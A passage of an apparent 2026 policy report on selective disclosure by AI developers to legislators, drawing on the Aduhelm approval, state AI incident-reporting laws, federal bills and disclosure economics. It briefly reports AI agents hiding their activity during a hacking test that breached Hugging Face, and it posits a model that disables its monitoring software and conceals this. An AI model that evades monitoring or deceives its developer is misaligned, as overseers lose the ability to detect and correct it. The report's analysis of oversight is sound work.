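When asked whether they could treat the successful trial as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked, ten of the eleven outside experts voted no and one was uncertain. They also had the statisticians' criticisms, so the joint document did not hide the dispute from them, even if it gave more weight to the favorable side.

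### The approval and what it shows

In April 2021, after an internal council also responded unfavorably, FDA leaders turned to a different route, accelerated approval. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure, such as a laboratory result, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For Aduhelm, the substitute measure was the reduction in plaque.

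Dunn had told the outside experts in November that the FDA was not using plaque as a substitute for effectiveness, and the agency never asked them about accelerated approval. The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021. Three of the experts resigned in protest.

The FDA suggested approving Biogen's drug Aduhelm for Alzheimer's patients in general, although the trials had included only people in the early stages of the disease. Biogen's own staff worried about the lack of evidence for other patients, but the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found no sign that the company had told the FDA directly about these concerns. A month after approval, following public criticism, the FDA narrowed the prescribing instructions at Biogen's request. The agency had already known whom the trials included, but Biogen had withheld its experts' opinion of what the data could support. AI developers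 could easily do the same when briefing legislators.

The private meetings may not have caused the approval. The head of the FDA's biostatistics office stated his office's objection at the final briefing, so the agency's leaders knew about it. Senior officials from outside Dunn's office still supported accelerated approval, and some stressed how badly patients needed a treatment. They might have decided the same way even if Biogen had attended only a few meetings. But without a full record, nobody can tell how much the company shaped the analysis those officials received.

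In an internal review finished eight days before the approval, the FDA called the joint document inappropriate in this case and recommended better records. It found that the amount of collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate given the need for a treatment. After the House report came out, the FDA told Fortune (2022) that it was the agency's job "to frequently interact with companies" to get the information it needed. It also told ABC News that it had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

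The agency had a point about frequent contact, since more conversations can mean more scrutiny and a rule that discouraged them might leave officials knowing less. But these benefits do not explain why staff failed to write down what was said, or why the statisticians had to leave the group.

### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), who audits the FDA, later examined whether other drugs had similar problems. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reviewed 24 drugs. The inspector general chose ten because interviewees had raised concerns about them, and 14 at random. Only three approvals, including Aduhelm's, raised serious concerns. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) noted that the review found no malfeasance or systemic flaws.

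Poor records were more widespread. Aduhelm's official file documented only 13 meetings with Biogen, five of them during the year of joint work, when House staff had counted more than 50 working-group meetings. The file also mentioned four meetings without minutes or summaries. Across all 24 drugs, the inspector general found 152 meetings:

| Record in the file | Share of meetings |
|---|---|
| Full minutes | 50% |
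| Brief summary | 26% |
| A mention, with no minutes or summary | 24% |

Some of these files date from the 1990s, so the figures do not measure the FDA's current practice, but they show that an agency can fail to keep minutes even when it has an established system for taking them.

The FDA accepted a recommendation to improve its records but rejected one to define when its accelerated approval council must advise on a drug. HHS OIG closed both on May 18, 2026, listing the first as implemented and the second as unimplemented. The August guidance requires minutes for formal meetings, which companies request through the official procedure. It would not by itself cover informal calls and emails like the 66 in the Aduhelm case.

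Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial, which might have settled whether the drug helped patients. The FDA had not forced it off the market. In 2022, Medicare had restricted coverage to patients in certain trials. Biogen reported only $3 million in revenue from the drug for 2021, after projecting that it could eventually earn $18 billion a year. The FDA has since given full approval to two other drugs that reduce plaque, lecanemab and donanemab. Their success makes the FDA's theory about plaque look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but it does not show that Aduhelm helped patients.

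### What AI briefings could borrow

The package of evidence is the easiest feature to copy. A committee could decline to attend a demonstration until the developer had answered standard written questions. For a hacking demonstration like Anthropic's in May 2026, these might cover how many times the model had attempted the task, how often it had succeeded, whether anyone was defending the target, and whether the company had changed the test after seeing early results. Staff could send the answers to an outside expert if the material was unclassified and any secrecy agreement allowed it. The meeting could then focus on whatever the expert found unconvincing.

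Legislators would have to write the questions for AI briefings themselves, whereas drug companies ask most of the questions at FDA meetings because they want advice on winning approval. A developer that set the agenda could keep the discussion on its model's scientific achievements, as OpenAI apparently planned to do at the White House in July.

Minutes would be nearly as easy to adopt. Committee staff could write a page or two on what the developer claimed, declined to answer and promised to send, then give the company a chance to object. If Sam Altman's meetings with senators on July 29 had followed the FDA's 30-day rule, the minutes would have been ready by August 28, six days before OpenAI released Astra. Senators could have compared them with the report on the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI published on August 26. Given what happened with Aduhelm, it would be sensible to log calls and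 emails too, at least by date, participants and subject. Otherwise, a developer could save its most important points for a phone call.

Deadlines need more adjustment. A drug takes years to develop, so a company can wait 75 days for a meeting, but an AI developer might release a new model in that time. A committee could ask for the package a week before an ordinary briefing, such as a planned product preview, giving up some speed for better preparation. It could waive the rule in an emergency, such as an attack in progress, as long as the answers followed soon afterwards.

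Publication also needs a different trigger. The committee could use a model's release in place of drug approval, publishing the minutes and package 30 days later without trade secrets or instructions that could help attackers. But some models are never released to the public, including the prototype that OpenAI said was involved in the Hugging Face breach. To avoid keeping briefings about them secret forever, the committee would also need a fixed time limit, such as a year. Developers might say less if they expected publication. Drug companies accept publication, but they need the FDA's permission to sell their products.

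### What legislators lack

A drug company has a strong reason to tell the FDA about a problem early. It must eventually submit its trial results, the agency's scientists will examine them, and the agency can refuse approval. Across the two Booz Allen studies, the FDA approved only half of 185 applications in the first round. It is also far cheaper for the company to hear about a flaw before a phase 3 trial than afterwards.

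An AI developer briefing a senator has nearly the opposite incentive. Revealing a problem may lead the senator to call for restrictions, while a senator who isn't told has no scientists to find the problem and no power to stop the release. Congress can pass a law or a committee can issue a subpoena, but neither is a product review that the company must pass before it can sell anything. Government testers such as CAISI can supply some of the missing expertise, but under voluntary agreements they cannot block a release either.

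Expertise and legal power do not guarantee a good decision. The FDA had the authority to reject Aduhelm, and its own statisticians doubted the drug, but its leaders approved it anyway. The agency did publish a memorandum recording the biostatistics office's dissent, so doctors, insurers and Medicare could read the case against the drug when deciding whether to use or pay for it. When a developer briefs a senator on a model, there is usually no official dissent to publish, because nobody at the briefing has had the chance to examine the evidence and disagree.

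## Confidential reports required by law

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report to the state on the dangers of models they use internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike with a briefing, a developer cannot choose who receives these reports or skip one because the news is bad. But the reports go to state agencies, and little of their content reaches legislators.

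Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that voluntary transparency has failed. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They added that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose.

### What SB 53 requires

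Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

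| Document | Who must produce it | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least yearly | Company website |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | At or before release | Company website |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |
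| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The internal-use summary comes closest to a briefing on an unreleased model. Unlike the public transparency report, it can cover a prototype that the company never plans to sell. But the developer writes its own framework for assessing the risk and sends the state only a summary of the result.

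SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban on misleading statements matters because selective disclosure can mislead, and federal law rarely punishes it in a briefing. The ban is not limited to written reports, so as written it could cover what an executive tells a legislator in private. However, a court might refuse to apply a California law to a conversation with a US senator in Washington, and the state attorney general would first have to find out what the executive said.

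Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on fines covers only large developers.

### From the developer to a legislator

Suppose on March 1, 2027, an unreleased model in use at a large developer turns off the software that monitors it and hides this from staff. News of the incident would reach a California legislator in five steps, losing some information at each.

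1. **Discovery.** Employees have to notice what happened and understand it. OpenAI says its staff did not understand the warning sign they saw in May 2026. The state never hears about incidents that nobody recognizes.
2. **Classification.** The company decides whether the incident meets the legal definition. Deceiving the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Near misses can drop out here.
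3. **The report.** If staff discover the incident the same day, the report is due by March 16. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The company can keep the logs.
4. **State review.** The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report. It or the attorney general may forward the report to the Legislature, but neither has to, and both must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. If they hold it back, legislators lose the chance to act quickly.
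5. **The annual report.** From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out identities. The March incident would probably appear in early 2028, ten months after it happened.

By then a legislator might learn that the office had reviewed four incidents, two of them involving internal use, but could not tell whether all four had happened at the same company. That would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to tighten the law.

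Legislators would find it even harder to obtain the internal-use summaries. SB 53 expressly allows the state to send incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, but the clause does not list these summaries, and the annual report covers only incidents. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A committee could still ask for them, but to get them it would have to persuade the office or use its own legal powers.

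Journalists and outside experts cannot request either document, because SB 53 exempts both from the state's public-records law. The California Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw that someone could still exploit, but a poor reason to withhold the number of reports each company files. Publishing those numbers would let outsiders see which companies never file any.

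The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much depends on the second step. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported anything close to that. The fourth is deception of the developer. OpenAI's agents hid some of their activity during a hacking test, so the company could not easily say the test was designed to elicit concealment, but it could still argue that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026.

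*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so the group now includes people with experience and interests on both the developers' side and the government's.

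### Faster reports in New York, outside audits in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governor Kathy Hochul had first proposed a 15-day deadline, the same as California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators had wanted developers to also report threats they believed were imminent. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

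The shorter deadline mainly helps a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In the example above, that office would have the report by March 4, but New York's legislators would not necessarily see it sooner than California's. The office will issue annual reports, according to Government Technology. These will start in 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

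Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same template as the other two. The law also requires incident reports and periodic summaries about internal use, according to BillTrack50. It adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires such an audit, and that the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

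The auditor's report goes to the Illinois emergency agency and the attorney general, and the developer publishes a redacted version, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Illinois legislators can therefore read an auditor's account of a named company. California's anonymized totals neither name companies nor include an outsider's account of them.

The audit tests only compliance, though, so an auditor could find that a developer followed a weak framework. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to offend it. Federal officials apparently want outside checks sooner than Illinois does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire safety auditors by December 31.

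### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed three national versions of these duties, none of which has become law. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would examine models or developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on July 23 with sponsors from both parties; Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it without a Republican co-sponsor | Independent verification organizations |
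| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3 | Independent verification organizations, with government approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would cover more incidents than SB 53. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified. Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). State attorneys general could also opt in to receive non-public reports, so a California official might automatically get reports that a member of Congress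 would have to request. One critic objected in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that the July bill did little to set up the office that would handle these reports.

Under the MONITOR Act, developers would have to show their evidence to get approval, much as drug companies do. In September, Schiff had already used *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) to praise the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks.

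The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that idea, since its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and again before release. A developer would find it much harder to describe a model selectively if a government employee had already tested it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting and civil penalties. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would not apply until September 2028.

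All three proposals will expire if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority.

These proposals would mainly give information to the Commerce Department. Committees that oversee the department could ask for it but might not get it, given the administration's secrecy about its testing framework. A clause modeled on the law for secret weapons programmes would help. It could require the regulator to send incident reports to the chair and senior minority member of named committees within a fixed time, with any dangerous details in a classified annex.

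PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a separate House bill, introduced on June 25, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Unlike incident reports, these reports could warn the government before anything went wrong.

### Employees as a second source

Every report described so far depends on what the company chooses to write down or show an auditor, but employees can reveal what it left out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents.

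If a covered employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027, the attorney general will send the Legislature a yearly anonymized report on employees' complaints.

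The law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include state legislators or outside evaluators. A US senator might count as a "federal authority", but the law does not define the term. California's older whistleblower law also protects employees who testify to a public body that is holding a hearing or inquiry, if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of law. An employee would therefore be safer answering a committee's questions than calling a legislator unprompted.

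A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why the missing evaluators matter. On October 9, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

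The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. METR's president had testified to the Senate about the breach nine days before the announcement, but the timing alone does not show that OpenAI retaliated. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, which rules applied, and whether OpenAI had enforced those rules against others.

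SB 53 would probably not have protected conversations with METR, even if all three researchers were covered employees with serious concerns, because METR is not on the law's list of protected recipients. This gap matters to Congress because outside investigators learn less if a company's staff are afraid to speak to them. A legislature could add approved evaluators to that list while still letting companies punish people who leak model parameters or customers' data.

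SB 315 creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections for employees in Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The original plan for New York's law would have barred companies from firing employees who flagged risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggests that this federal act, the June discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, also included whistleblower protections. Jacobs and her co-sponsors did not mention whistleblower protections when they announced the SAFE AI Act. Unlike whistleblowers, however, the act's evaluators would work for the government, so the developer could not fire them.

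### Objections to compulsory reports

Companies object most readily to the cost. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Audits do take money and engineers' time, but a short incident form costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little. Different state laws also don't always require different paperwork. IRMI's list of what a New York incident report must contain matches California's four items, so a developer could send nearly the same text to both states. New York's tighter deadline of 72 hours may be a greater burden, since it could pass while engineers are still trying to stop the incident. California lets developers amend a report later, which makes it less risky to file an early and incomplete one.

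SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. That would spare companies some work, but it could leave state legislators less informed. The federal rule does not have to require companies to report to California, and the state's annual report covers only incidents its own office has reviewed.

Leaks are a more serious problem. An office that collects every developer's account of its worst incidents is an attractive target for spies. Sending full reports to all 120 members of California's Legislature would make a leak more likely, and developers might write less as a result. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by giving full reports to a few committee leaders and a summary with company names to the other members. Some secrets may never be reported, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal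 agency. A company that tests models with the NSA under such a contract might not have to tell California the results.

Compulsory reports also tend to be cautious and legalistic. A company that can be fined for a misleading statement will choose its words carefully, and one that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep the framework vague. New York's negotiators tried to prevent this by requiring developers to describe their measures in detail and explain how they will "handle" risks, whereas California's law uses the word "approach". But no wording can make a company volunteer its doubts. An engineer in a private meeting may admit to a senator that nobody understands why a safeguard failed, which the company would be unlikely to put in a formal report. Legislators would learn most by reading the report first and then questioning the engineer.

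The hardest problem is choosing thresholds that will still make sense in a few years. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model even if it is extremely good at hacking, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident also excludes a model that does moderate damage thousands of times.

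California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the under secretary change the computing and financial thresholds without a new law. The under secretary would have had to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but could only have raised the thresholds.

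## Selective disclosure and regulatory capture across the cases

The cases differ in who controls the information and in what happens to a speaker who leaves some of it out.

| Case | Who initiates | Who chooses the content | Who can verify it | Record | What the public later gets | Penalty for omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos demonstration for House members, May 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic, by the chairman's account | Nobody in the audience, beyond what they saw | No known transcript | Attendees' recollections | Probably none |
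| NSA briefing on Mythos, spring 2026 | Unclear | The NSA | The NSA and Anthropic | Nothing public | A senator's remark and an anonymous correction | Mostly political |
| OpenAI's meetings with senators, July 2026 | OpenAI and Senator Warner | OpenAI, apart from senators' questions | Nobody outside OpenAI | None known | Altman's brief remarks to reporters | Probably none |
| Voluntary government testing | Developer and agency, by agreement | Testers, within the access the developer grants | Government testers | Agency files | A few reports; CAISI stopped publishing in 2026 | Little, unless the developer has a duty to disclose |
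| A-12 stealth bomber, 1990 | Secretary of Defense, by law | Pentagon officials | Analysts and auditors with access | Written reports and testimony | Inquiries and audits after the programme failed | Discipline for three officers |
| Drug companies' meetings with the FDA | Company | Company, following FDA requirements | FDA scientists | Official minutes, with gaps | Scientific reviews, if the FDA approves the drug | The FDA can reject the drug |
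| Incident reports under California's SB 53 | State law | Developer, within required fields | A state office, to a limited extent | Written reports | Anonymized yearly summary | Fine of up to $1 million for large developers |

In the three private AI sessions, the speakers largely controlled the content and risked little by leaving something out. Speakers face stricter rules when they need something from their listeners, such as when drug companies seek approval or the Pentagon seeks funding.

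The right to check a claim does not guarantee that officials will act on what the check finds. Government experts found the weaknesses in both the A-12 and Biogen's drug Aduhelm, but their superiors failed to pass on the warning about the A-12 and overruled the one about Aduhelm.

The public usually learned about omissions because something else went wrong, such as the cancellation of an aircraft or a break-in at another company. The table probably understates selective disclosure, since it cannot include omissions that nobody discovered.

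### When legislators cannot check a claim

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most economic theories of direct communication into those where speakers can withhold evidence but not fake it, and those where they can say anything without penalty. An executive talking privately with a senator is close to the second situation. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn when speakers face no penalty for lying.

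Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows where. A legislator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk, so a model with a risk of 0.6 should get rules of strictness 0.6. The developer wants rules 0.05 less strict than the legislator does. Each is worse off the further the rules are from what they want.

The developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the legislator believed exact numbers, a developer whose risk was 0.6 would report 0.55. The legislator would learn to add 0.05, so the developer would report an even lower number. But a coarse report, such as "low", "middle" or "high", can be credible, because understating the risk by a whole grade could make the rules much laxer than even the developer wants.

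Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the boundaries between the grades. The argument has four steps:

1. The legislator knows only the grade, so the best response is to set rules at its midpoint.
2. A developer whose risk lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two grades. Otherwise, developers just to one side of the boundary would switch.
3. The rule this developer wants, 0.05 below the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This happens only if the upper grade is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 narrower than the lower one.
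4. If there are three grades and the lowest has width w, then w + (w − 0.2) + (w − 0.4) = 1. This gives w = 0.533, so the boundaries are at 0.533 and 0.867.

Four grades would not fit, because the lowest would have a width of 0.55 and the highest a negative width of −0.05. If the developer wants rules laxer by 0.25 or more, even two grades do not fit, and the legislator learns nothing from the conversation.

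A legislator learns less from a reassurance than from a warning, because a developer that wants laxer rules has little reason to say the risk is "high" unless it really is. "Low" therefore covers more than half the scale, while "high" covers only the top 13 percent.

Developers may also overstate danger, for example to build support for rules that burden competitors. If the developer wanted rules stricter by 0.05, the boundaries would be at 0.133 and 0.467, and "high" would cover everything above 0.467. The legislator should then respond to the same warning by setting rules of 0.733 instead of 0.933. A legislator who does not know which way the developer leans cannot tell which response is right.

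The figure of 0.05 is illustrative, and a real developer may lean different ways on different questions. It might want strict limits on exports to China but lax rules on its own releases. The model also assumes that the speaker faces no penalty for a false claim. A company that expects to meet the same senators for years has a reputation to protect, but this discourages false claims only if the senators eventually learn the truth. Dean notes that another outcome is always possible, in which the speaker says nothing useful and the listener ignores what is said.

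### When a developer can prove its results

Legislators can learn much more from evidence that a developer can't easily fake, such as complete test logs. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom showed that buyers will assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion in work on warranties the same year.

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer, and at first only those above 0.8 publish their scores. The others average 0.4, so legislators treat silence as a score of 0.4. Developers between 0.4 and 0.8 now look better if they publish. Once they do, the silent ones average 0.2, and those above 0.2 have a reason to publish too. This continues until legislators treat silence as the worst score.

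In practice, companies often stay silent without facing this consequence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, suggested that this is because listeners may not know whether the evidence exists. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. Smith covers this explanation and later work in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Let q be the probability that a developer has a result, and T the score below which it hides that result. Silence comes either from developers with no result, who make up a share 1 − q of the total and would average 0.5, or from developers hiding a result, who make up a share qT and average T/2. A developer that scores exactly T must gain nothing by publishing or by staying silent, so T equals the average score behind silence:

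T = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT]

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is T = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a developer has a result | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |

At 100 percent, the threshold falls to zero, which is the argument for a duty to test. If legislators know that every developer has run a particular test, a developer that won't show its score can no longer pretend it has none. A duty to list tests works similarly, because legislators can see which results exist and ask for the missing ones. If a developer showed senators nine passed tests and left out a tenth, they would notice the tenth on the list.

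A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing if there is no duty to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller would fail to test and disclose only if disclosure was mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so it tests and discloses to dispel the suspicion. Under a duty to disclose, silence shows that the seller never tested, so it can skip testing without raising that suspicion. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information.

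Who designs the test also matters. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to reveal. A developer that writes its own safety framework, as SB 53 allows, can similarly report that a model "passed" without saying by how much. Legislators should ask what the model scored and why the developer set the passing threshold where it did.

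In these models, listeners draw the right conclusion from silence, but people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants decided whether to reveal information to others. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Members of Congress rarely get such feedback after a private briefing, because they seldom learn what the speaker left out.

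When a developer wants its model to look powerful, as in a hacking demonstration, it has reason to hide failed attacks, so the list of tests should include those too.

### What research on lobbying shows

Influence depends on whom legislators agree to meet as well as on what developers selectively disclose to them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organization requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. All the attendees would be campaign donors, but the organization told only a randomly chosen group of offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices knew they would be meeting donors.

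Because the choice was random, other differences between donors and non-donors cannot easily explain the gap. But the experiment measured access, not votes, and the donors were local residents rather than technology executives. The chief executive of a leading AI developer probably gets meetings without donating. The finding may matter more for a small start-up or a university researcher who wants to dispute what the chief executive said.

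AI companies and their backers are also spending heavily on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the money would go to Public First, an advocacy group. Leading the Future, an opposing group that favors lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million. The experiment does not show what such spending buys, since the money goes through outside groups, but legislators almost certainly notice it.

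*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. They supply information, political advice and labor, which let an ally with few staff do more on the lobbyists' issue than on others. On this theory, a briefing can have a large effect without changing anyone's mind. A senator who already favors voluntary testing might leave with talking points and draft text, while a colleague who favors licensing has to start from nothing. Comparing votes before and after the briefing would miss this effect.

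*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy, draws on interviews with 17 experts about how the industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 described advocacy and nine described information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals. These counts show which channels the experts consider important, but not how often the channels work.

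Newer work has not filled this gap for private briefings. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Agencies usually publish those comments, but researchers have no comparable collection of what executives told senators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and information asymmetry make capture more likely in technology. Policymakers who recognize their own ignorance seek help from experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

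*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more skeptical of one common version of the regulatory capture charge. It notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that would shut out competitors, and that many other groups, such as lawyers and health-care companies, could also try to influence an AI regulator. Legislators should therefore watch for lobbying by industries that want to restrict AI to protect themselves, as well as by developers.

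### OpenAI's case against mandatory approvals

In June 2026, Sam Altman campaigned in Congress against mandatory approvals for AI models. His campaign is a useful test because OpenAI also published the position it argued for in private. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) pointed out that approval requirements could hurt profits by delaying new models. OpenAI was also preparing to file for an initial public offering.

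The company's written blueprint, published on June 2, proposed making CAISI's evaluation mandatory for the most capable models before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan's main criticism was that the requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Several companies releasing models in the same month could overwhelm the testers, so a delay could occur without any one developer causing it. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

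The blueprint would also let developers influence the tests. CAISI would formally write the methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements they supplied. Khan considered some of this unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies, and recommended published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the agency. The companies would also decide what to redact from their public reports. A confidential, unredacted copy would at least let the regulator check those decisions.

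OpenAI had a reasonable argument against approvals, since an official with the power to block a release could use it carelessly or to punish a company. The Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic, issued ten days after OpenAI published the blueprint, strengthened that worry. Khan acknowledged the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and a release, but noted that the design also removed the only way to block one. Publishing a warning does not prevent a disaster, and a lawsuit against the developer comes after the damage and cannot undo it.

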